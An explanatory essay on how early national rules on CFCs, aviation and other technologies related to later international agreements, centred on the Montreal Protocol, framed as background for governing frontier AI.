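# National technology rules that came before international agreements, and what they suggest for frontier AI

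## National rules, treaties and the forms between them

Governments have often regulated dangerous technologies at home before agreeing on international rules. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The first international limits on CFCs followed in 1987. Environmental, shipping, nuclear and export policy all offer evidence on whether one state's early law helps or hinders a later international agreement, or makes no difference. The question now has practical importance for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some states have begun to regulate it on their own.

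A national law can make an international agreement more likely by showing other governments that a rule is workable and by giving the firms that must obey it a reason to want their foreign competitors under the same rule. It can also make an agreement less likely by tying the country to technical standards that nobody else wants, or by letting other countries enjoy the benefit at no cost to themselves. Sometimes an accident or a scientific finding leads to both the law and the agreement, in which case the law came first but did not cause the agreement.

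### Legal forms

National rules are the laws, regulations, export licences and funding conditions that one state adopts for activity under its own authority. The U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926), for example, was an act "to encourage and regulate the use of aircraft in commerce". European Union law also counts as national here, although many states share it, because it governs a single market.

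A treaty is a written agreement that binds states in international law once they have consented to it. The standard definition, in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), applies whatever the document's title. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong binds them both, while the governments that issued the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment meant only to state aspirations. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives both examples and explains that whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, which is often hard to establish.

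Environmental negotiators frequently divide the work between two treaties. A framework convention sets general duties and procedures, and a protocol, which is a later treaty under it, sets specific limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a framework convention, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol is the protocol that put figures on particular chemicals. The attraction, according to the United Nations guide, is a simpler and faster way of making treaties. (The word "protocol" has other uses in diplomacy, including amendments to old treaties and optional extras to new ones.)

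Governments can also make a political arrangement, which is not legally binding and which each participant carries out through its own legislation. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, for instance, apply common export guidelines through their national licensing systems. Scholars of international relations use "regime" more broadly, to mean the whole set of shared rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern an issue, with or without a treaty. The ozone regime, for example, includes the convention, the protocol, the later amendments and the regular meetings at which governments review them.

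A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, but the state must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and the time between the two steps allows its government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never ratified it, so the protocol's limits never bound it. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions as they apply to that state.

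Ratification takes full effect only when the treaty enters into force and becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. Multilateral treaties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications before this happens, and some require that certain kinds of state be among them. This can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

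### Why one state's rules may not be enough

International arrangements are slow, and a state has little reason to use them if its own law can solve the problem, but often it can't. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so a kilogram does the same damage wherever it is released. A state that cuts its own emissions bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, and other states can undo that benefit by emitting more.

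Production can also move. A chemical company can build its next plant in a country without the rule, and a shipowner can register a tanker under another flag. The regulating state then loses the business and may still suffer the harm. Even if nothing moves, foreign firms that don't pay for compliance can charge less and take customers from those that do. A government can apply its rule to imports or visiting ships, which protects its own market but does nothing about a foreign factory that sells to foreign customers.

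These difficulties vary greatly between technologies. An operator cannot move a nuclear power station to avoid safety inspections, but fallout crosses borders easily. With missile parts, if one country refuses to sell a rocket motor and another sells it, the buyer still gets the motor and the first country loses the sale. The case for agreement may therefore rest on shared harm, competition or rival suppliers, and which states need to take part depends on which of these applies.

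### The two-level game

A national leader may want an international agreement but be unable to make one. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one, and legislators, party figures, domestic agencies and interest groups sit at the other. A sensible move at one table, such as promising to raise energy prices, may be ruinous at the other. The leader cannot keep the two apart for long, because both sides will see whether prices rise.

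Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. According to Putnam, a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant but privately welcomed the pressure. Putnam thought the three governments would very probably not have made these changes without the summit, though he conceded that this is hard to establish.

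Putnam generalised from this by separating bargaining between negotiators (Level I) from each country's decision on whether to accept the result (Level II). He used "ratification" for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that a deal needs. For example, a trade union can defeat an agreement with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme, even if parliament never votes on it. A country's *win-set* is the set of all possible Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home if the only alternative were no agreement. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

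Larger win-sets therefore make agreement more likely, but they also weaken a negotiator's bargaining position, because the other side knows it can push for more. The economist Thomas Schelling had made this point decades earlier, and Putnam quotes him on an American negotiator whose position is "constrained by law". Foreign governments can see that the negotiator cannot give way, so they may give way themselves, or the talks may collapse. A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government makes a promise in good faith and then fails to get it approved. Partners who expect this will be wary of signing, even if they think the negotiator is honest.

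Disagreement at home can sometimes enlarge a country's win-set, the set of deals it could ratify. Putnam imagines two possible deals, A and B. Suppose 45 per cent of constituents want A but prefer no deal to B, another 45 per cent want B but prefer no deal to A, and the last 10 per cent prefer B but would accept A. Either deal then beats no deal by 55 to 45. If instead 90 per cent would accept only A, only A can pass. A country with one firm policy can therefore be harder to reach a deal with than a divided one.

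Existing regulation fits easily into Putnam's scheme, though he did not treat it as a separate factor. In an invented example, two states are bargaining over a single percentage cut in a pollutant that would apply to both. The second state would accept any cut up to 50 per cent. The first has no law yet, and its industry, fearing the expense, can block any cut above 20 per cent, so the range for agreement is 0 to 20. The first state then orders a 40 per cent cut at home. Its firms buy the new equipment and stop fighting a treaty at that level. Its legislators will reject any treaty below 40 per cent, because a lower common level would mean weakening their own law. If they would accept a cut of up to 60 per cent, the range for agreement becomes 40 to 50. If the home law had required a 55 per cent cut, there would be no level that both states would accept.

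A national law can make a strong agreement possible but also rule out a weak one that the other side would have signed. The model alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger, because that depends on who bears the burdens and how rigid the law is. The model also leaves out influence across borders unless one adds what Putnam calls reverberation, where pressure from abroad changes opinion at home. He thought this usually helps agreement but can produce a backlash, particularly when the pressure comes from a country the public regards as an adversary.

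The legal form of an agreement also affects how easily a government can approve it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 of 100 senators can block one. Governments sometimes use an exchange of notes instead, a pair of matching letters that together make an agreement, and the United Nations guide lists the wish to avoid legislative approval as one of the reasons. A political arrangement needs no ratification, although a government may still need new domestic law to carry it out.

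### The cases and their dates

The table gives the dates for seven technologies or problems. "First" in the second column means the earliest major national rule on each one.

| Case | First major national rule | International instrument | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1978: US ban on most CFC aerosols | 1985: Vienna Convention; 1987: Montreal Protocol | Framework convention and protocol |
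| Tankers | 1990: US Oil Pollution Act, requiring double hulls | 1992: double-hull amendments to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships | Amendment to a treaty |
| Personal data | 1973: Sweden's Data Act | 1980: OECD privacy guidelines; 1981: Council of Europe Convention 108 | Non-binding guidelines; treaty |
| Missiles | 1982: US presidential directive on exports of nuclear-capable missile technology | 1987: Missile Technology Control Regime | Political arrangement |
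| Nuclear safety | 1954: US Atomic Energy Act, which introduced licences for civil reactors | 1994: Convention on Nuclear Safety | Treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | 1976: US National Institutes of Health guidelines | No treaty on laboratory research | None |
| Climate | 1990: Finland's carbon tax | 1992: UN Framework Convention on Climate Change; 1997: Kyoto Protocol; 2015: Paris Agreement | Framework convention; protocol; treaty under which each state sets its own target |

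The gaps run from two years for double hulls to forty for nuclear safety, but they depend heavily on which national rule is counted as the first, and other choices would be equally defensible. The United States had tanker safety laws in the 1970s, and it licensed arms exports long before 1982. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, three years before Sweden.

### Aviation: the treaty first

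National rules need not come first. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, the Allied powers drew up a convention on air navigation from a British draft and a French one, and opened it for signature on 13 October. It came into effect on 11 July 1922 (Bouve, 1935, *Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention*). Technical annexes covered matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and signals, and an international commission could amend most of them. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, describes this commission as its precursor in its history *Building on a Strong Foundation*.

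The United States signed the Paris convention with reservations. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, it had no federal regulator of civil aviation until President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Britain had legislated before the convention, passing an act on aerial navigation in 1911, and replaced that act in 1920 with one that gave effect to the convention.

The American law changed what the US government wanted from the older treaty. The President sent the convention to the Senate on 16 June 1926, less than a month after the act. In February 1929 the State Department asked the Senate to suspend action because the Department of Commerce wanted to try out its own air regulations first. Later that year, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (MacCracken)* (1929), a letter of instructions for a conference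 on revising the convention, the Secretary of State observed that the American rules were much less complex than the annexes. Simpler annexes, closer to the American rules, would make ratification easier to recommend. The State Department also told the chairman not to support Germany's proposal that countries register aircraft according to where the owner lived, because the 1926 act allowed private aircraft onto the American register only if a US citizen owned them.

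The United States never ratified the convention. Some American lawyers objected that the Senate might lack the power to approve a treaty that let a foreign commission rewrite the technical rules. In 1935 Bouve, a Washington lawyer, was still answering this objection, which he thought was mistaken.

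## Unequal burdens on industry and the Montreal Protocol on ozone

An unequal burden is the cost that national rules place on a state's own firms but not on their foreign competitors. These firms can ask their government either to repeal the rule or to persuade other governments to adopt it. Repeal costs them less, so they will normally try that first, and their complaints may not help bring about a treaty.

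Firms may come to prefer a treaty if they expect more regulation at home whatever other countries do. A hypothetical chemical company might earn 100 a year with no new rules, 70 if a treaty limits every producer, and 40 if its own government acts alone. If there is no treaty and the chance of its government acting alone is *p*, the company can expect to earn 100 − 60*p*. This is less than 70 when *p* is above one half, so the company is then better off with the treaty, although it would still prefer no new rules. For the threat of regulation to have this effect, the company has to believe that its government would regulate again without the others, and a statute or a court deadline is more convincing than a speech.

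American CFC producers carried an unequal burden from 1978 but did not support international limits until September 1986. This eight-year delay makes the ozone case useful because it helps separate the effect of the burden from the effect of the threat.

### The first American rules, 1974–1980

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, suggested that CFCs could destroy much of the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989), a law review article, gives them a lifetime of up to 120 years. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

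Spray cans were the obvious place to start restricting CFCs. At the time, aerosols accounted for more than half of American use of the two main ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy (McDonald 1989). Spraying also releases the gas into the air immediately, while the gas in a refrigerator may stay there for years.

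DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, owned more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, traced the company's policy partly through interviews with its officials. DuPont told Congress and the regulators that it was safe to wait two or three years for better science. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but also warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs.

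Before the federal ban on CFC aerosols, consumers wrote to Congress in large numbers and stopped buying sprays. Oregon banned the sale of spray cans containing CFCs, and New York required a warning label. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other brands followed. These changes put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1978 press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*, emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about two-fifths before the ban began.

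The EPA and two other agencies ordered that ban in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them on 15 December. Shipments of remaining stock between states had to end on 15 April 1979. The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, such as some inhaled medicines and aircraft maintenance products. Sweden's ban was due to start on 30 June 1979, and Nangle lists Belgium, Canada and Norway among the countries that also banned CFC propellants. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, chose a milder policy. Its members cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from 1976 levels and agreed not to add CFC production capacity.

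Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other US manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban, but they give no source for it. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers. The American producers therefore probably lost sales more because their home market shrank than because European rivals took their customers. Some of that shrinkage would have happened without a ban, because the brands were already switching away from CFCs. Profits still suffered, as American plants had too much capacity and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. European firms, meanwhile, went on selling to spray-can makers.

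A second law, the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, mattered more for the future. It required the EPA, after a study, to propose controls on any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger public health, even without proof that harm had already occurred. It also called on the President to seek international agreements. In October 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the EPA published notice of a plan to freeze emissions from the remaining uses, such as refrigeration and foam. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the agency intended eventually to ban the chemicals altogether.

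DuPont and other producers and users responded by forming the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the plan. They did not ask for a treaty, and they soon had little reason to. New Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 put the expected ozone loss at only 2 to 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. In 1983 the EPA told Congress that it had no immediate plans to go further. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It now stopped funding the work because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. The burden was still unequal, but *p* in the invented example was now close to zero.

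### An aerosol ban against a production cap, 1977–1985

Governments had been discussing CFCs since a meeting in Washington in April 1977, and UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, sponsored many of the later talks. By 1983 Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland had formed the Toronto Group, which wanted a protocol with real controls alongside a general convention. The United States joined them late that year. EPA officials had argued for this because the United States already had similar rules at home, according to Militello (2019). *The Battle of Montreal*, as that history is titled, relies heavily on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick.

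The Toronto Group wanted a ban on non-essential aerosols, which would have cost the United States almost nothing because it had imposed one in 1978. In late 1984 the European Community proposed a ban on new production capacity. Its members had already agreed to this among themselves, so it would have cost them almost nothing either. Each side could present its proposal as the responsible course while leaving the other to make most of the changes.

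Both sides had reasonable objections. European factories had spare capacity, so a cap on building new ones would have let output rise for years. A plant built to make 100 units but making only 65, for example, could have increased production by more than half. The cap would also have preserved existing market shares and put countries without spare capacity at a disadvantage. An aerosol ban would have cut emissions quickly but left all other uses free to grow, as they already had in the United States. Aerosols were also still the Europeans' largest use of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

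In January 1985 the Toronto Group offered a combination of aerosol cuts and a capacity cap. The Community, the Soviet Union and Japan rejected it because everyone would have needed new regulations. In Putnam's terms, the deals that each government could get approved at home did not overlap, partly because existing national rules had given each side a position it could easily defend.

The unequal burden also worked against agreement because it gave the burdened firms' competitors an advantage they did not want to lose. European companies cited the American losses as a reason to keep their old products and thought that failed talks would strengthen their position, according to Militello. France, Italy and Britain, which had some of Europe's largest CFC producers, were the main opponents of international controls.

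The Vienna Convention of March 1985 covered only what governments could agree on without resolving this dispute. Its parties promised to cooperate in research, exchange scientific, commercial and legal information, and take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer, but they did not limit any chemical. The conference also adopted a separate resolution, proposed by the United States, asking UNEP to restart talks and aim for a control protocol in 1987. Even this worried some American officials. Allen Wallis, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, advised against signing the convention because he expected, correctly, that it would lead to international regulation.

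### The threat returns, 1985–1986

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported large losses of ozone above Antarctica. NASA's satellites confirmed them by August, and by October the seasonal loss was nearly 60 per cent. Atmospheric models had predicted only a slow decline over many decades. Scientists did not yet know whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible. By the time an expedition found strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, in late 1987, governments were already signing the Protocol.

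Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had offset the reductions from the aerosol bans. According to McDonald's figures, companies that reported to the American chemical industry's trade association made 812,522 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, under 600,000 in 1982 and 806,476 in 1987.

In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 notice. It argued that the notice amounted to a finding that CFCs endangered the public, and that the Clean Air Act therefore obliged the agency to regulate. In a settlement, the EPA agreed to propose regulations by 1 May 1987 or explain why it would not. The deadline later moved to 1 December 1987, with final rules due by 1 August 1988. The settlement meant that the agency could no longer put off deciding whether to regulate. In March 1986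 the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, said that the agency did not need proof of actual ozone loss before it acted, and EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up.

DuPont began its own review in June 1986. Two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models similar to those in a 1985 international assessment, using the latest production figures. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The Alliance endorsed international limits in September 1986, and DuPont, which had waited for the Alliance to act, announced its own support that month. According to Falkner, DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front against CFC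 limits.

DuPont had a commercial reason as well. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned it little since the late 1970s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the research budgets to make them. Customers would not pay such prices voluntarily, so a market for substitutes would exist only if governments restricted CFCs. Some observers thought expiring patents had influenced the decision, but DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe.

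This also helps to explain why DuPont had fought the aerosol controls of the 1970s. The aerosol ban took customers away from DuPont, because spray-can makers replaced CFCs with other gases or mechanical pumps and DuPont had no substitute ready to sell them. Refrigerators and air conditioners, however, still needed a fluid much like a CFC, so a limit on those uses gave DuPont the chance of a better business.

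DuPont's new position was still cautious. The company supported a cap at about existing levels but saw no scientific case for immediate cuts. In discussions of ending production, its officials wanted 20 or 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough. In early 1987 they would accept only limits that allowed some growth.

### The split in the Reagan administration

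The State Department's negotiating position of November 1986 called for a freeze, followed by cuts in stages of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, with trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. Formal talks began the next month. Two Senate bills of 1987 would have phased out 95 per cent of CFCs. Members of Congress also drafted restrictions on trade with countries that would not share the burden, so foreign producers risked losing American customers if the talks failed. The State Department encouraged American environmental groups to have their European and Japanese counterparts lobby their own governments, a deliberate attempt at what Putnam called reverberation.

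The administration was divided. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified records, has collected papers from the dispute. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed a second round of cuts. Hodel also wanted every country to bear the same burden, and other opponents wanted the United States to refuse to ratify until all nations had accepted strong controls. That condition had some appeal for people worried about unequal burdens, but nobody could have met it, and insisting on it would have ended the talks.

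In May 1987 the President's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs of controls with the value of the lives they would save. It estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared worthwhile. The economists had started out sceptical, and they left out cataracts and non-fatal cancers, which would have raised the estimated benefits.

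The second paper is a letter from Secretary of State George Shultz to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet council handling the issue. Shultz warned that if the United States reversed its position, it might end up with unilateral controls. State Department officials expected that without a treaty the courts would make the EPA cut CFCs anyway, leaving American firms to bear the cost alone. Officials who cared mostly about industry therefore had a reason to support the treaty even if they doubted the science.

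Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers. On 24 June he initialled every option the State Department and the EPA had recommended. The documents do not show what persuaded him. Benedick credited Shultz, and the National Security Archive thinks the economists' analysis must also have played a major role.

### What the Protocol required

On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Later accounts differ on its signatories and on the dates and numbers for its limits, so the figures here come from the treaty as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

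| Chemicals | Limit on yearly consumption | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs | 1986 level | 1 July 1989 |
| Five CFCs | 80 per cent of 1986 level | 1 July 1993 |
| Five CFCs | 50 per cent of 1986 level | 1 July 1998 |
| Three halons | 1986 level | 1 January 1992 |

Similar limits applied to production, with a margin of 10 or 15 per cent so that producers could supply developing countries or move output between plants in different member states. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-113, the main solvent for cleaning electronics, counts as 0.8 of a tonne of CFC-11.

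The Protocol limits each country's total production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals and lets its government decide which uses to cut. This resolved the negotiators' dispute over whether to ban aerosols or cap factory capacity, because neither side had to adopt the other's law. The Protocol also allows parties to take stricter measures, so the United States could keep its aerosol ban.

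The 50 per cent cut was the hardest part to agree on. The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed a second stage, as did Hodel's group in Washington. One possible compromise was to require a later vote in favour before the extra 30 per cent took effect. The final text instead follows the position Reagan had chosen in June, that the cut takes effect unless the parties vote to stop it. One UNEP draft left the timing open, at eight or ten years after the treaty entered into force, and would have let a two-thirds majority representing half of world consumption cancel the cut. The negotiators raised the consumption requirement to two-thirds of the parties' total, so countries that used more than a third of that total could keep the cut in place.

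Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as they kept their use below 0.3 kilograms per person. China and India had still not joined in 1989, and McDonald thought they were waiting to see what help they would receive.

Article 4 restricted trade with states that did not join. Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and parties that did not object to the list would then ban imports of those products from non-parties too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have affected much of the electronics trade. Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies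 for such exports.

The treaty had separate rules for exports of the chemicals themselves. From 1993, developing countries that used the ten-year delay could not export them to non-parties. Other parties could, but the treaty counted those exports as part of the seller's own consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party left one tonne less for domestic customers.

These measures made staying out less attractive. A company that moved a CFC plant to a non-party could not sell the product back to member states, and a country that relied on exporting refrigerators risked losing its customers in every member state. Access to a single large market can have a similar effect, as in tanker safety. Article 4 also exempted any non-party that could show it was meeting the Protocol's limits, so the parties could say they were penalising countries for their conduct rather than for not signing.

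The Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if it had at least 11 ratifications representing two-thirds of 1986 world consumption. This condition protected American producers from being bound almost alone. The United States ratified in April 1988. On 1 August 1988, its court deadline, the EPA issued regulations to carry out the Protocol once it entered into force, whereas it had issued the 1978 rules without waiting for other countries.

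### The cheapest cuts were already gone

The Protocol required the same percentage cut from every industrial country, but the cost of meeting it varied. In a hypothetical example, two countries each use 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1974, half of it in aerosols. One bans aerosols in 1978 and uses 50 tonnes in 1986. The other does nothing and still uses 100. To cut its 1986 level by 50 per cent, the first country must eliminate another 25 tonnes, all from uses where CFCs are harder to replace, such as refrigeration. The second can meet its target by banning aerosols, as the first did twenty years earlier.

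The real figures were close to this. In 1986 aerosols took 52.6 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the European Community consumed, according to McDonald. The Community could come close to its 1998 target by ending the use of CFCs in aerosols, for which cheap alternatives already existed. (The figure leaves out the three other controlled CFCs, so aerosols made up a smaller share of the total it had to cut.) Its governments soon negotiated a voluntary agreement with aerosol producers to reduce their use of CFCs by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. European manufacturers gained more time than American ones to work on the difficult uses.

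Japan's position differed from Europe's. Nearly half of the CFCs shipped there in 1986 went into cleaning, mostly of electronic parts, and only about 9 per cent seems to have gone into aerosols. The cost of a common percentage cut therefore depended on a country's industries as well as its past laws.

A state that regulates early may thus burden its industry twice, first when its own rule takes effect and again when a treaty measures cuts from a later year. The Protocol's preamble notes the precautionary measures that some countries had already taken, but its limits gave no credit for them. American producers accepted this anyway, because they were comparing the treaty with what the EPA might impose on them alone. Some also hoped to profit from the replacement chemicals.

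### Explanations for the agreement

Benedick argued that American leadership was vital to a strong treaty. The United States did propose the resolution that restarted the talks, put forward deep cuts and press for trade measures. But Benedick had led the American team in the negotiation he was judging, and the records show that his government nearly abandoned its position in the summer of 1987. Leadership also doesn't explain why the United States got nowhere with controls in 1984 and 1985. Militello makes a related argument, that the Protocol was a way to impose on the world a level of protection already in force in the United States. This fits the aerosol ban proposed in 1984 and 1985 better than the 1987 treaty, which required cuts that the United States had not yet made.

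The political scientist Peter Haas gave more weight to a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and brought it into governments and UNEP. There is good evidence of their influence. DuPont's own scientists used methods from the international assessment, and the Alliance's change of policy reflected the same work. But scientific reports had also helped to stop regulation in 1982 and 1983, when estimates of ozone loss fell. In January 1985, European negotiators dismissed American evidence of a possible ozone collapse as alarmist. In 1986, European and American firms had access to the same papers but wanted different limits. Science can explain the renewed concern, but governments and firms also had to decide what acting on it was worth to them.

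Historians disagree about how much the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole affected the talks. Militello believes the effect was negligible, while Maxwell and Briscoe call the discovery a political trigger. The lawsuit against the EPA came before the discovery, and DuPont's review used models that had not predicted the hole, so neither depended on it. The discovery may still have mattered by making strict regulation at home look likely. Steed and Fay were reacting to the political climate as well as to their models.

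Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise corporate interest, and Falkner adds that firms had power because governments relied on them to find substitutes. DuPont's expected profits explain why it could accept a treaty, and its support was important to American negotiators. But CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes by then, yet it did not ask for limits in 1980 or 1983. Its financial motive had existed for years before it changed position, whereas the renewed threat of domestic regulation was recent. The final 50 per cent cut was also more than DuPont had wanted. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary, and they did not expect climate negotiators to have all three.

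Falkner's stronger evidence comes from the years after Montreal. American and French producers invested in HCFCs, substitutes that still do some damage to ozone, while the British company ICI moved faster towards HFCs, which contain no chlorine. In the early 1990s most European governments pressed for an early end to HCFCs and the United States resisted, which nearly reversed their roles from before 1987. But the producers did not get everything they wanted. Electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent. Congress passed a tax on CFC sales in 1989 and set limits on HCFCs in 1990.

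The threat of further American regulation connects these explanations better than any one of them does. Scientific concern made new rules more likely, and the Clean Air Act gave the environmental group grounds to sue. This gave industry a reason to prefer a treaty, as it did officials who would otherwise have opposed one. The threat mattered less to European producers, who stood to gain if only American firms faced new rules. They accepted the Protocol because they could meet its limit largely by cutting aerosol use, and because the trade measures made it costly to stay outside.

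The 1978 ban's contribution is hard to measure. Later statistical studies examine how much the Protocol changed emissions, not why governments signed it. American firms did not seek a treaty until eight years after the ban, and the ban helped set the two sides' positions in the early talks. Its most useful effect may have been on DuPont's expectations in 1986. The company had already seen Washington restrict one of its best-known products before the science was settled, so it had good reason to think Washington would do it again.

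## Whether an agreement changes conduct or records it

The American aerosol ban came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, but that timing doesn't show that the ban, or the threat of more American rules, helped to cause the Protocol. Nor does it show that the Protocol led states to cut CFCs by more than they would have without it. Either claim could be true without the other. An accident might prompt a treaty that changes everyone's behaviour, even if earlier national laws played no part in bringing it about. National laws might also lead to a treaty that requires nothing more than they already do.

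A codification is an agreement that only records what its parties already do or had already decided to do. An agreement's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so much of the argument over the Protocol is about how to estimate it.

### A worked example

Suppose three states, A, B and C, emit the same gas. Each cut is worth 5 to A, 4 to B and 1 to C, or 10 in all, no matter who makes it. A can make two cuts, one cheap and one more expensive, and B and C can make one cut each.

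| Cut | Cost to the state making it | Benefit to that state | Benefit to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| A's second | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| B's | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| C's | 12 | 1 | 10 |

Without an agreement, A makes its first cut and no state makes any other. An agreement can add A's second cut and B's cut, because each costs more than the state making it gains but less than the group gains. If A and B promise each other these two cuts, A gains 5 from each at a cost of 8, which leaves it better off by 2. B gains 4 from each at a cost of 7, which leaves it better off by 1. C gains 2 without making a cut. C's own cut is not worth making, even for the group.

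Suppose the three states sign a treaty that requires only A's first cut. A will comply fully, without inspections or penalties, and the treaty will have changed nothing. The deal between A and B is more valuable but harder to keep. B could save 7 by quietly skipping its cut and would lose only 4. But if B expects A to abandon its second cut in response, B has a reason to keep its promise, because it would then lose 8 to save 7.

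A cannot trade its first cut for anything, because B knows that A will make it anyway. The United States may have been in A's position on CFCs. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) compared the ozone and climate treaties and concluded that acting alone on ozone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States.

### The codification argument

In the early 1990s many treaty scholars were optimistic about compliance. They had found that states usually keep their commitments even without enforcement, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. Technical help and better reporting therefore seemed more useful than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted much of this evidence but objected that states choose which treaties to make, and rarely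 put years of effort into one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues imagined a school board member who wants to know whether a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier music. A high rate of compliance may likewise mean only that states have signed treaties that are easy to follow.

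They also modelled two states that each start with a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper agreements need longer punishments. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent reduction, but even permanent punishment cannot support a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

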